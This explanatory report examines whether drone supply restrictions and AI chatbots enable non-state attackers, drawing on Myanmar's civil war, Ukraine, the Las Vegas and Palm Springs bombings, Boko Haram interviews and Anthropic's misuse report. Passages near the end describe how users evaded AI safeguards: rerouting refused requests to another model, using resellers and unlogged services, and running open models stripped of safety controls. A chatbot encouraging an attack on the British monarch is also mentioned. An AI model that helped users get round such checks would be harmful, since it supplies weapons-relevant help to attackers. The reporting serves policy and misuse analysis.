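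Kallenborn worries that one drone's mistake could spread through a whole swarm, and a professional army has strong reasons to fix that before using a swarm. Russell points out that someone attacking civilians could use a much less careful system. Terrorists might therefore accept autonomous weapons while armies still consider them too unreliable, just as they might settle for a biological weapon no army would want.

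### What armed groups have fielded

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from a UN expert group, provisionally defines an autonomous weapon as a system that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The 13 drones in Syria did not meet this definition because, according to War on the Rocks, the attackers had programmed them to fly to a predetermined target.

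The most cited possible case of non-state actors using autonomous weapons comes from Libya. Russell writes that, according to the UN, Turkish-made Kargu drones reached non-state actors there despite an arms embargo and were used in 2020. The manufacturer had advertised the Kargu as capable of autonomous attack. A UN report published in 2021 said that retreating fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged", which Russell takes to mean that the drones chose their targets. That wording is not enough to establish this, because a drone with an autonomous mode can also attack under a pilot's control. The forces using the Kargus were fighting for Libya's internationally recognised government, with Turkey's support. So although the case is good evidence that such weapons can get past an embargo, it is weak evidence that an independent armed group can field them.

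Dass (2026), in *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*, reports that lone attackers and small cells, including Islamic State supporters and right-wing extremists, increasingly try to use commercial drones for surveillance, transport and attacks. The Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon* forecasts that violent extremists will take new tactics from the war in Ukraine. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that, according to activists, armed drones able to strike targets independently had been used in a few conflict zones but not widely adopted (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News). The report attributes none of these uses to an armed group.

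None of these accounts confirms that a non-state group without state support has used a weapon that selects its own targets. Such an attack could have happened without being confirmed, because witnesses usually can't tell whether a person or a program was steering a drone. Without a confirmed case, predictions about terrorist swarms still rest on what the technology could do.

### The treaty talks

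Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. The convention works by consensus, so any one of those countries can block a decision. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a legally binding agreement in 2026. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva that November, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules, and a clear majority of states backed the idea.

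The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November without launching negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how supporters gave way on the last night. Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone. States now have until 2028 to produce an instrument whose content and legal force are undecided. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while Tegmark complained that states had merely agreed to talk for a fourteenth year.

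Russell's argument depends on the ban he wants, which would cover development and manufacture as well as use. Even a successful negotiation might not have produced one. According to Løvold, several of the drafts in Geneva would mainly have clarified or codified existing humanitarian law, adding new rules only where states found them necessary. Rules about how armies use a weapon would still let factories make it, and any surplus could reach the black market.

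In 2022, Russell suggested two ways around the consensus rule. The UN General Assembly can adopt a treaty without unanimity, as it did with the nuclear test ban in 1996, or willing states can negotiate outside the UN, as they did with landmines. Either route could produce a ban without Russian or American consent. But the ban would bind only the countries that joined, and neither Russia nor the United States, two of the leading developers of these weapons, has shown any sign of joining.

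## 2021 to 2026: what happened when commercial drone supply was restricted

Myanmar's civil war is the closest thing to a test of whether restricting civilian drones reduces attacks. Armed groups there built their air forces from drones made for farmers and photographers, and in late 2024 China, the main source of those drones, began to restrict exports to them. The case is more informative than that of the Islamic State, whose drone force declined while it was losing its cities, because Myanmar's groups still held large areas and were fighting for more. But the army they were fighting changed its own methods in the same months, which makes the effect of the restrictions hard to isolate.

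### How the resistance built an air arm

Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government in February 2021, and war followed. Hundreds of groups now fight the junta. Some are ethnic armies that have existed for decades and run their own weapons factories. Others formed after the coup and had little money, few guns and no aircraft.

The main source on the resistance groups' drones is ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data), which records political violence around the world. ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025) combines its event data with 17 interviews, held in spring 2025, of resistance members, soldiers who had joined the movement against the coup, journalists and independent analysts. The first reported drone attack by a resistance group was in December 2021. By mid-2025 ACLED had recorded more than 2,100 strike events by these groups at over 600 locations.

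Drone skills spread fast among Myanmar's rebel groups. DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025) describes young people from the cities who taught themselves from online videos, including footage of the war in Ukraine, and then shared what they knew with the ethnic armies. One group's drone unit had about 60 members, led by a 27-year-old engineer. The first attacks came about a year before ChatGPT's public release, so the groups started without advice from AI, but they still had to buy the drones.

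The resistance groups' greatest success was Operation 1027, an offensive that three ethnic armies launched in northern Myanmar in late 2023. The three armies had been buying drones in bulk for months. In *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight*, a study for the London School of Economics, Arnold (2026) writes that drones probably dropped more than 20,000 bombs during the operation. By the end of 2024, resistance groups held over 40% of the country.

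### The request to China

According to ACLED, a deputy minister of the junta visited China in September 2024 and asked it to block exports of drone parts and dual-use goods to the resistance. A Burmese-language report by Radio Free Asia (2026) dates a similar appeal to a security conference in China in September 2023. These may be two appeals, or one of the dates may be wrong. The date when China acted on the request matters more, and Arnold puts it at November 2024. The junta also reportedly ordered the arrest of people who sold or imported such goods inside Myanmar.

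ACLED's interviewees said groups were increasingly unable to get all the parts they needed, and that most drones cost twice as much as in 2023. One expert said the price of an agricultural drone that groups use in combat had risen from the equivalent of about $3,000 in 2023 to around $6,250.

Strikes by resistance groups also fell, from more than 130 events in January 2024 to fewer than 40 in February 2025, according to DW's report on ACLED data. Over the same period, the army's strikes rose from five or six a month to nearly 50.

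A group with $300,000 could have bought 100 of these drones in 2023, at $3,000 each, but only 48 at the later price of $6,250. A group that raises its money in Myanmar's currency, the kyat, may have lost more buying power. If the kyat also lost a third of its value against the dollar, a fixed budget in kyat would buy only 32% as many drones as in 2023.

The 48% is uncertain because it is based on two prices from one expert for one type of drone. The engineer who spoke to DW said that some small attack drones cost only a few hundred dollars. Nobody has published the groups' budgets, and the supporters abroad who send money for drones may have given more as prices rose.

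Besides China's restrictions, ACLED attributes the higher price to border closures, inflation and the fall of the kyat. A weaker kyat should not by itself raise a price expressed in dollars, but it could if the expert converted kyat prices at an official exchange rate that no longer matched the market. Part of the apparent doubling would then come from the conversion.

### What ACLED's numbers count

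ACLED counts strike events rather than drones, and it records several strikes on the same place on the same day as one event. One quadcopter dropping a single bomb therefore counts as much as twenty drones bombing a base. In November 2024 resistance groups sent 24 drones against an air base and an army division's base at Meiktila, in central Myanmar, which would add only one or two events to the total. The bombs dropped in Operation 1027 alone outnumber all the resistance's recorded strike events since 2021 by more than nine to one.

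The data count events, not the drones used in each one, so they are a poor measure of supply. If a group that used to send six drones on each attack can now get only three per attack, its supply has halved but the number of events stays the same. If the group instead keeps sending six and attacks half as often, the number of events halves too.

ACLED also records a drone strike that happens during active fighting as a battle, so the count of drone strikes leaves it out. This could matter a lot in Myanmar, where, according to Arnold, the war moved from scattered guerrilla attacks to pitched battles for towns in 2023 and 2024. ACLED may have recorded some of the missing strikes as battles.

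The choice of months also exaggerates the decline. January 2024 came soon after the start of the resistance's most successful offensive. The 2,100 events between December 2021 and May 2025 average about 50 a month. The February 2025 figure is more than two thirds below the January 2024 figure, but it could be only about a fifth below that average.

### Causes that arrived together

DW reports that resistance strikes had been falling sharply since early 2024. The export restrictions began in November 2024, so they cannot have started the decline, although they may have deepened or prolonged it. Progressive Voice's *Changing Conflict Dynamics in Myanmar* (2026), which also uses ACLED's data, found that armed clashes increased steadily between 2021 and 2024, so a general lull in the fighting is not a good explanation for the early part of the decline.

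Several other changes could have reduced the number of strikes.

| Change | Timing | Likely effect on resistance drone strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Conscription | From February 2024 | The army regains the soldiers it needs to attack |
| Jamming | Army spreads jammers widely during 2024 | Groups lose drones and fly the rest more cautiously |
| The army's own drones | Bulk purchase in mid-2024 | Groups lose fighters and have to defend territory |
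| Border closures | By early November 2024 | Imports of all kinds cost more and take longer |
| Export restrictions | From November 2024 | Fewer drones and parts reach the groups |
| Ammunition shortage | From late 2024 | Groups mount fewer offensives of any kind |
| Weak currency and inflation | Throughout | Money raised in Myanmar buys less |

Jamming is probably the strongest rival explanation. A jammer cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, and by 2025 the army had improved jammers at almost all its major bases. ACLED found that groups lost drones and flew the rest only when conditions seemed safe. One small group in the north-western Sagaing region said it had gone back to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones.

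The army also copied its enemies' use of drones. Arnold reports that it bought 2,000 to 3,000 agricultural drones from China in mid-2024 and set up a directorate of drone warfare that July. ACLED dates the request to block exports to September, and Eleven Media Group's *Defence Minister engages with Beijing-based advanced tech firms on bilateral cooperation* (2024) reported that Myanmar's defence minister discussed drone production and air defence with Chinese companies in Beijing that month. So China helped the army buy drones while making it harder for resistance groups to get them. ACLED's analyst told DW that the army could order a thousand drones at once in the time a resistance group spent trying to get two.

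China also put pressure on the resistance in other ways. AsiaNews (2024) reported in early November that China had blocked exports through areas held by the Kachin Independence Army, an ethnic army in the far north, after the group refused to stop fighting the junta. This affected ordinary trade as well as drones. According to Arnold, China also pressed armed groups along its border to stop supplying ammunition to the rest of the resistance. A lack of ammunition may lead a group to call off an attack even if it has plenty of drones.

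Arnold adds a cause unrelated to China or the army. The resistance's innovation with drones levelled off during 2024, and he detects "a certain complacency" in groups that kept using tactics that had worked before. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage described a similar plateau in armed groups' use of drones generally. If Arnold is right, strikes would have become less effective even with a steady supply of drones.

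### Why the causes do not add up to 100%

It is tempting to ask what share of the decline the export restrictions caused. The question may have no single answer, because higher prices and jamming make each other worse. In a simple model, the number of strikes a group can carry out is:

strikes = (budget ÷ price per drone) × strikes per drone before it is lost

If the price increase cuts the number of drones to 48% of its old level and jamming halves the number of strikes each drone completes, strikes fall to 24% of their old level. Undoing either change would roughly double the number of strikes, so each can seem responsible for half the decline or more.

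If the seven drones that the small group in Sagaing lost were of the agricultural type, replacing them would have cost $21,000 in 2023 and $43,750 in 2025. Jamming losses that a group might have tolerated at the 2023 price could end its use of drones at the 2025 price.

By the model's rough estimate, the price increase alone would have cut strike events to 48% of their January 2024 level, but they fell to 31% or less. Jamming and other causes could explain the rest of the drop, which fits the interviews. But the estimate assumes, without good evidence, that budgets stayed the same, that events rise and fall with the number of drones, and that the whole price increase happened between those two months.

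### Data that would isolate the effect of supply

The most useful missing figures are how many drones each group received every month, how many it had in stock, and how many it lost and why. Stocks matter because February 2025 was only about three months after the restrictions began, and a group that had bought in bulk could still have been flying drones it bought earlier. The full effect on strikes might have come after the period covered by the figures that people cite as evidence of it.

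Monthly prices for the same model would help too, especially if researchers could compare them with what farmers in neighbouring countries paid. An increase that appeared only in Myanmar, and only from November 2024, would point to the restrictions rather than general inflation.

The best study design would compare groups that depended heavily on Chinese supply with groups that did not. Suppose strikes by the dependent groups fell from 100 a month to 40, while strikes by the others fell from 100 to 70. If both faced the same jamming and the same intensity of fighting, the dependent groups would have carried out 70 strikes a month without the restrictions, so the restrictions would have cut their strikes by about 43%. In reality, a researcher would have to allow for differences in the groups' wealth, terrain and enemies.

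Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, and armed groups have good reasons to keep this information secret. The 17 interviews provide some of the missing evidence. Resistance members blamed both jamming and supply. They are likely to know which drones they could not buy, but are less able to judge how many strikes they would otherwise have carried out. A commander may also prefer to blame a foreign government for a decline partly caused by his own tactics.

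### From 2025 to late 2026

The case became harder to interpret after early 2025, because the resistance began to lose territory. ACLED's *Ahead of elections, Myanmar’s military capitalizes on foreign support* found that the army's air and drone strikes increased by around 30% in 2025 and that the army reversed some of the resistance's gains. Stratsea's *Myanmar’s Drone War* describes China-mediated negotiations in October 2025 in which ethnic armies gave back towns they had captured. A group that has given back a town has fewer workshops and can reach fewer army bases, so a further drop in its strikes would be weak evidence about supply.

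But attacks continued, including some on well-defended targets. On 8 February 2026, forces led by the Kachin Independence Army reportedly destroyed a radar station at an air base in Myitkyina, the capital of Kachin State. Four days later, drones attacked the city's airport. Mizzima could not verify the damage (*Myitkyina airport targeted by FPV drones as resistance forces ramp up attacks*), but local outlets reported that the airport suspended its evening flights. Stratsea reported that defenders intercepted the attack and that it did not damage the airport.

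On 20 February a drone hit a passenger aircraft at the same airport shortly before take-off, damaging its nose, fuselage and tail. Nobody claimed responsibility. One theory is that the drone was heading for the army headquarters next door and crashed into the aircraft after guards shot it down. Stratsea considers the attack a serious escalation, because resistance forces had generally avoided civilian targets.

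These attacks show that at least one well-resourced force still had working drones more than a year after the restrictions began, but not how many. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* (2026) counts 40 drone strike events by the junta and 12 by the People's Defence Forces, the main family of groups formed after the coup, up to 25 February 2026. It attributes none to the Kachin Independence Army. The radar station attack may be one of the two unattributed events, or it may have been attributed to another group or missed. The count is consistent with ACLED's finding that the army had overtaken the resistance, but the two organisations' methods differ too much to combine their numbers into a single trend.

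By September, resistance forces had attacked another air base. The Myanmar news outlet DVB (2026) presented the attack as a sign that the drone war would widen. The junta was still trying to improve its defences. In July it had held an exercise with Russia that included anti-drone warfare, according to Burma News International's *Myanmar-Russia joint military drills signal need for resistance forces to stay alert*.

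The junta's diplomacy is good evidence that supply had not stopped. On 29 November 2026, Min Aung Hlaing, who led the coup and is now president, asked Thailand's prime minister to prevent illegal shipments of drones into Myanmar. He had made a broader request about weapons in August. Radio Free Asia notes that armed groups across the country still use drones widely. Burma News International's *Thai Authorities Seize Advanced Drones Intended for Smuggling into Myanmar* reports that Thai police seized four drones in July that were allegedly bound for Myanmar. A seizure like this shows that people still buy drones and that some of those drones don't arrive, but it doesn't show what share is lost.

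People on the resistance side disagree about how much tighter controls would hurt. In Burma News International's *Thai-Myanmar Talks Gain Momentum as Junta Seeks Crackdown on Border Arms Flows*, a former army captain warns that groups in the east rely heavily on outside supplies. A resistance commander replies that the border is too long to police and that his side captures about 70% of its arms from the army. His figure covers weapons in general, and he has an interest in sounding confident. Still, an insurgent army can capture arms from its enemy, a source of supply that no export control affects and that a lone attacker doesn't have.

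### Ukraine: a state replaces most of its Chinese parts

Ukraine has faced the same dependence with much greater resources than any non-state group. It has an arms industry, a national budget and wealthy allies, and it makes far more drones. Fulco writes in *Ukraine Cuts Chinese Drone Dependence, But Critical Gaps Remain* that the country relied almost entirely on Chinese components for its military drones in 2022. It has since reduced that reliance drastically, but still needs some Chinese parts that are hard to replace at the necessary scale and cost.

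The most precise figures come from Ukrainian customs. Kullab (2026) reports in *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine’s drone arsenal* (Associated Press) that nearly 90% of the country's imported drone parts came directly from China at the beginning of 2024, compared with 28% in the first eight months of 2026. The true decline is probably smaller, because some parts recorded as European were very likely made in China. The figures also exclude parts made in Ukraine. One Ukrainian manufacturer, Vyriy, used Chinese suppliers for nearly 90% of its components three years ago and says that 70% to 80% are now Ukrainian.

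China had been tightening its controls on drone exports for several years. Kullab reports that the controls delayed deliveries and raised costs but did not stop the flow of parts. The pattern was much the same in Myanmar, where there was far less money to spend on the problem.

An executive at TAF Industries, a large Ukrainian manufacturer, told Kullab that giving up Chinese parts completely might raise costs by up to 60% and reduce output by roughly as much. On a fixed budget, a 60% increase in costs would reduce the number of drones by only 37.5% (1 ÷ 1.6 = 62.5% of the original number). If the executive's estimate of production is right, the rest of the loss must come from something money can't quickly fix, most likely a lack of factories.

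Ukrainian firms design thermal cameras but, for lack of factories, import the sensors inside them. Another executive estimated that Europe makes about 600,000 of these sensors a year, while Ukraine needs 4 million, so buying every European sensor would cover only 15% of Ukraine's need. Hood reports in *Ukraine's Drone War Exposes An Uncomfortable Reliance On China* that Ukraine obtained a waiver from European Union procurement rules in August 2026 so that it could keep buying Chinese components.

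Ukraine, a motivated industrial state, has therefore not fully replaced Chinese mass production after four years of war. This supports the view, central to Russell's case for banning autonomous weapons, that industrial production is hard to replace at scale. A non-state group that wanted tens of thousands of drones would face the same problem without any of Ukraine's advantages.

The Ukrainian evidence is much less informative about small attacks. A shortage of more than 3 million sensors is a crisis for an army, but it has no clear effect on someone who wants a single drone. China is hard to replace because of its low costs and enormous volume, and a small attacker needs neither. He may still fail for lack of skill, money or a safe place to work, but Ukraine's difficulties are not evidence that he will.

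### China's licences of autumn 2026

China changed its export rules again in the autumn of 2026. From 18 November, exporters need a licence to send certain drone engines, motors and other components abroad. Some of the listed engines are of a kind Russia uses in its long-range attack drones, according to The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026). Ukraine's sanctions commissioner thanked China for the controls and asked it to enforce them strictly, but said they did not cover some critical parts in Russian drones.

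Vivdych (2026) emphasised in *Licensed, not banned* that the rules license exports rather than forbid them. An exporter must ask the Chinese government for permission, and officials can approve one sale and refuse another. The effect on supply will depend on how many applications officials refuse, and whose. The rules took effect less than three weeks ago, so it is too early to see any result on the battlefield.

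A licensing system lets a government favour some buyers over others. A researcher at RUSI, the British defence institute, told Kullab that China could direct more material to Russia while restricting supplies to the West. In Myanmar, China sold drones to the junta and restricted them for its opponents. ACLED found that the army's drone strikes had killed at least 191 people by mid-2025, at least 158 of them civilians. Restricting the resistance's supply may have reduced its attacks, but it also strengthened the army, whose drones were killing civilians. Whether supply controls protect the public therefore depends partly on who decides which buyers to refuse.

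Licensing might at least produce better data, because officials who process applications learn how many parts exporters want to ship and where. If China published those totals or shared them with researchers, it would be easier to tell whether drone attacks fall when approvals fall.

### What a restriction changes

The clearest effect of the restrictions was higher prices. Buyers in both wars reported higher costs, although in Myanmar the currency and border closures also contributed. The next clearest effect was delay. Zachary Abuza, who studies South-East Asian insurgencies at the National War College in Washington, told DW that China may have slowed the groups' purchases but "certainly didn't stop" them. A delay can be decisive for an army that needs drones before a town falls, but it matters less to someone planning an attack who can choose the date.

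A restriction probably also reduces the number of drones that groups can field, because it raises prices and their budgets are limited. This is an inference from prices and interviews, since nobody has published a count of the drones. The reduction is unlikely to be even across groups. ACLED notes that groups with more resources, such as the Kachin Independence Army, coped with the army's jamming while smaller ones had to change tactics, and richer groups should likewise cope better with higher prices. The attack on the radar station in February 2026 is consistent with this, since one of the richest groups reportedly carried it out. A restriction may therefore reduce the number of groups using drones more than it reduces the danger from the strongest of them.

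Supply restrictions could make drones worse or better. Groups in Myanmar that cannot get every part they want presumably end up with less reliable machines. The briefing note *Drone warfare and technological change in Myanmar* describes them as increasingly dependent on cheap adaptation while the army pulls ahead. In Ukraine, however, an analyst in Kyiv told Kullab that domestic factories can redesign a part within days, whereas a change can take months to pass through a foreign supply chain. An actor with its own industry may therefore end up better equipped after a restriction, though at great expense, but most non-state groups have no such industry.

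There is no sign that the restrictions determined whether attacks happened at all. Groups adapted, and the 2026 attacks came after more than a year of controls by the country that makes most of the world's consumer drones. The size of the price increase suggests why. An attacker who wants one agricultural drone needs an extra $3,250, which some people could save in a few months, while a force that wants 100 a month needs an extra $325,000 every month it keeps fighting.

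## 2023 to 2026: what attackers are known to have done with AI advice

A lone attacker who can afford the parts for a device may still be unable to make it work, and a chatbot might help him do so. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, police, prosecutors and AI companies have described a growing number of violent people who consulted chatbots, but very few of these accounts include evidence that AI let someone make something he could not have made without it.

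### Propaganda, planning and production

Most early use of AI by extremists was for propaganda, which needs no parts or workshop. The Council of Europe reported in August 2025 that terrorists had begun using AI to produce propaganda quickly in many styles and languages. Officials feared operational use but had mostly not yet seen it. The report does describe a chatbot that encouraged a mentally unstable man to attack the British monarch in December 2021. Like the Islamic State plotter who steadied a nervous bomber in Germany, the chatbot gave encouragement, which is different from technical advice.

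By October 2026 there were more cases of AI being used to plan attacks. Excluding propaganda, ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026) counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. In late August 2026, for example, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack. They allege that he used AI "in the potential planning" but have released few details.

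A plot can involve AI without involving any manufacturing. The Associated Press's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies on 3 December, after AI chats were linked to a mass shooting in Canada. A gunman with a factory-made weapon faces no manufacturing barrier, so a chatbot that helps him plan or sustains his resolve could matter a great deal. In Europe, recent attackers have mostly used knives, vehicles and arson. The count of eleven plots is therefore a poor guide to how often AI has helped someone build a weapon.

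### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Green Beret, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the vehicle exploded. According to MPR News' *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning* (2025), the explosion slightly injured seven people and did almost no damage to the hotel. The local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called the use of AI a "game-changer" and said the explosion was the first incident he knew of on American soil in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a particular device.

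We know from McMahill's statement that Livelsberger consulted ChatGPT, but not whether he needed to. Livelsberger belonged to the army's special forces and had deployed twice to Afghanistan, so he probably knew more about weapons than most civilians. McMahill spoke less than a week after the explosion, when investigators were still examining Livelsberger's laptop and phone and were not certain what had set off the blast. They could hardly have known yet how much ChatGPT had contributed to the device.

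The limited damage is not good evidence that the advice was useless, either. Livelsberger left notes calling the explosion a stunt meant as a "wake up call", and officials said his writings indicated he did not intend to kill anyone else, according to an Associated Press story in the AI Incident Database. McMahill doubted that the searches could have raised any flags beforehand, the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported.

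A far more destructive bombing gutted a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025, killing the bomber, Guy Bartkus, and injuring others. Officials called the site possibly the largest bomb scene ever in Southern California (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025, *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs*).

Bartkus used a chatbot and also had an accomplice. The Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* cites AI chat application records showing that he researched explosives in January 2025. Three days later Daniel Park, who shared his belief that people should not be born without their consent, came to stay for two weeks. Prosecutors alleged that Park had already sent him large quantities of chemicals, that the two men spent part of the visit "running experiments" in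 a garage, and that Park paid for more chemicals days before the attack. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the FBI said Bartkus had access to a large quantity of commercially available chemical products.

According to prosecutors, Bartkus had materials, a place to work, a partner and more than three months between the joint experiments and the bombing. The chatbot gave him some information, but the Justice Department did not say that he would have failed without it. The alleged supply of chemicals also began before the chatbot research, and probably before Bartkus could have used ChatGPT. Prosecutors dated the first purchases to October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's public release, according to Straight Arrow News' *Fertility clinic bombing suspect dies in federal custody*.

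Park died in custody weeks after prosecutors charged him, so no court will test these allegations against him. Both men who knew what the chatbot had contributed are now dead. The case is good evidence that a bomber consulted AI and then built a powerful device, but the accomplice and the months of preparation are at least as plausible an explanation for his success as the chatbot's advice.

*Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (Talker News, 2026) reports a more recent case, in which a police raid on a "doomsday prepper's" apartment led to the evacuation of 80 properties. Even with his full chat history, it would be hard to tell whether ChatGPT was to blame, because investigators would also need to know what he could have found or worked out without it.

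### Boko Haram's own account

The most detailed evidence about an organisation comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, who has studied Boko Haram for almost a decade, conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members for the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports her finding that both major factions used AI for weapons support, tactical planning, secrecy and post-mission reviews. According to ADF Magazine, the group had specialised units for AI and trained its members to use it.

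Earlier research relied mainly on such groups' online traces, which pointed mostly to propaganda and recruitment. France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) quotes Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, as saying the interviews supported what his own research had begun to find. Some of the difference between the interviews and the earlier research is probably due to method, since groups publish their propaganda but hide their weapons work.

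Former Boko Haram members told Juelich that AI had helped them make their explosive devices more powerful, according to ICCT. If they are right, AI improved bombs the group made, which nobody established in Las Vegas or Palm Springs. But Boko Haram was making bombs long before chatbots existed, so its bomb-makers could probably recognise a bad answer. The testimony is therefore more informative about whether AI can help an existing workshop than about whether it can replace one.

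The Decoder reports that one faction, Islamic State West Africa Province, used AI to help its fighters copy motorcycle jumps from a film. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. If those 26 were all who tried, more than two-thirds died. Another former fighter told Juelich that "trial and error can kill you" and that AI gives accuracy, according to Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). For the motorcyclists, however, AI did not remove the need for trial and error. AI had not replaced in-person teaching either, since the Islamic State's leadership still sent drone trainers to this branch.

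These accounts come from former members of the group, who may misremember or exaggerate. Nobody measured the devices before and after the group began using AI, or compared units that used it with units that had only the internet. Sources also disagree about when the interviews ended, which makes it harder to tell which generation of models the fighters had used. France 24 says the latest interviews took place in mid-2025, while the Washington Examiner says they continued into 2026. Juelich acknowledges the limits of her research, and according to Small Wars Journal (2026), she thinks AI may currently give such groups uplift only in planning attacks and troubleshooting.

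### Rocket engineers in Yemen and hackers everywhere

AI companies can see conversations that police usually find only after an arrest. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes misuse of its Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes six cases involving conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

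The Yemeni case is the closest to a non-state group using AI to produce a weapon. A cell in the north of the country used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software. Anthropic blocked many but not all of the cell's requests. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, which appears to have failed, and within hours its members asked Claude why. Anthropic found no evidence that they had fielded a working device. It did not name the group, but Volz's New York Times report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, says the context makes clear that it was the Houthis.

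This is better evidence of useful AI help than either of the American explosions, because Claude did work that would otherwise have required trained programmers. But the cell already had a rocket and somewhere to fire it, and the Houthis have had Iranian help with weapons for years. Anthropic says the people in its weapons development cases already had expertise and access to hardware. The software may still have been useful even though the test failed, since early versions often fail, as the Provisional IRA's mortars did. The test also does not show how much sooner the cell reached that stage because of AI.

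In one of the Russian cases, a small team, probably freelancers, used Claude to write software for a swarm of drones that could select their own targets. The team ran simulations and loaded code onto circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report that any drones flew. The team claimed to have government funding, but Anthropic could not verify this.

Attackers who needed no physical product had very different results. Anthropic describes individuals and small groups who used AI to run hacking campaigns that a year earlier would have required many skilled operators. In one case, criminals stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. In another, attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Attackers can test and correct software in minutes but have to rebuild a rocket after each failure.

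The contrast fits the view that physical production still limits what AI can do for an attacker, but it may partly reflect what Anthropic can observe. Stolen files may pass through the conversation when Claude carries out a hacking operation, whereas Anthropic learns the result of Claude's help with a rocket only if someone comes back and mentions it.

### Five biology cases

The September report also describes five cases in which "working scientists" used Claude for research that could have helped develop biological weapons. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had published evidence of this kind before. Three cases involved viruses and two involved venoms or toxins. Several of the scientists were connected with state-supported research, and one grant application proposed work at a military research institute. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries,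 and did not claim that they intended harm.

The help varied widely. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic's safeguards restricted the virus work to the company's weakest models, and Anthropic judged the help limited and mostly clerical. In another case, a much stronger model drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. The two toxin projects went ahead largely unimpeded because Anthropic had designed its filter to keep novices from making known weapons, not to stop specialists working on new compounds.

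Anthropic banned the accounts and used what it learned to revise its safeguards. In the military institute case, it also informed other AI companies and governments. Those scientists had reached Claude through a platform whose operator was back within days, and the research continued. Headlines that said Anthropic had "blocked" efforts to build biological weapons were misleading, because much of the work went ahead and nobody had established that it was meant for weapons.

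The company said the cases were evidence of significant dual-use research by people linked to states of concern, who routinely evaded its controls. It did not consider them evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". It wants to offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

Outside experts disagreed about what the cases meant. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who read the report before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Weber's description goes further than Anthropic's account. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that Anthropic did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon.

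Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (*Anthropic report*, 2026) that nobody could tell from the cases whether the work was connected to a weapons programme. He pointed out that the pathogens were existing public health threats and that the American military also studies infectious diseases. A user who hides their identity may be working for a secret programme, but may also be a scientist in a blocked country who wants the best available tool. Another expert, who spoke anonymously, thought the users could be legitimate researchers seeking the same help their American and European colleagues get.

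Koblentz's argument is stronger than Weber's, given the published evidence. He would want to see the researchers' publications, funding and other signs of a weapons programme, but Anthropic disclosed too little for outsiders to check any of these. Weber may be right about particular cases, but readers can't tell which.

Even on Weber's reading, the cases provide little evidence on whether AI lets an untrained person overcome a manufacturing barrier. These users were trained scientists, unlike the novices in most trials of AI's effect on practical work, and some of them had laboratories and probably virus samples. Claude mostly helped them plan, analyse and write. If a project takes two years and AI saves a month of paperwork, it finishes about 4% sooner. AI's help could matter more if it improved an application enough to win funding that the project would not otherwise have got, but the scientists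 would still have to do the laboratory work.

### Why the record is incomplete

Anthropic can see only what people do with its own models, and not all of that. One account in the biology cases belonged to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, and some users reached Claude through services that kept no record of their conversations. The platform used by the virus researchers sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, so an investigator at either company would see only part of the exchange. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not name the other model or say whether it answered.

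The most careful attackers are probably the least likely to appear in company reports, because a model that someone runs on his own computer leaves no record with any company. This matters because open models stripped of their safety controls complied with almost every request in a test by Tech Against Terrorism. The Yemeni cell had already built simulation tools that worked offline without Claude, so after banning its accounts, Anthropic could no longer see what the cell did.

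Companies publish these cases voluntarily. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic for disclosing its findings but pointed out that no American policy requires companies to assess their models for such risks. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, and it has a commercial interest in how the public sees its models and safeguards. A rise in published cases could reflect more misuse, better detection or more willingness to publish.

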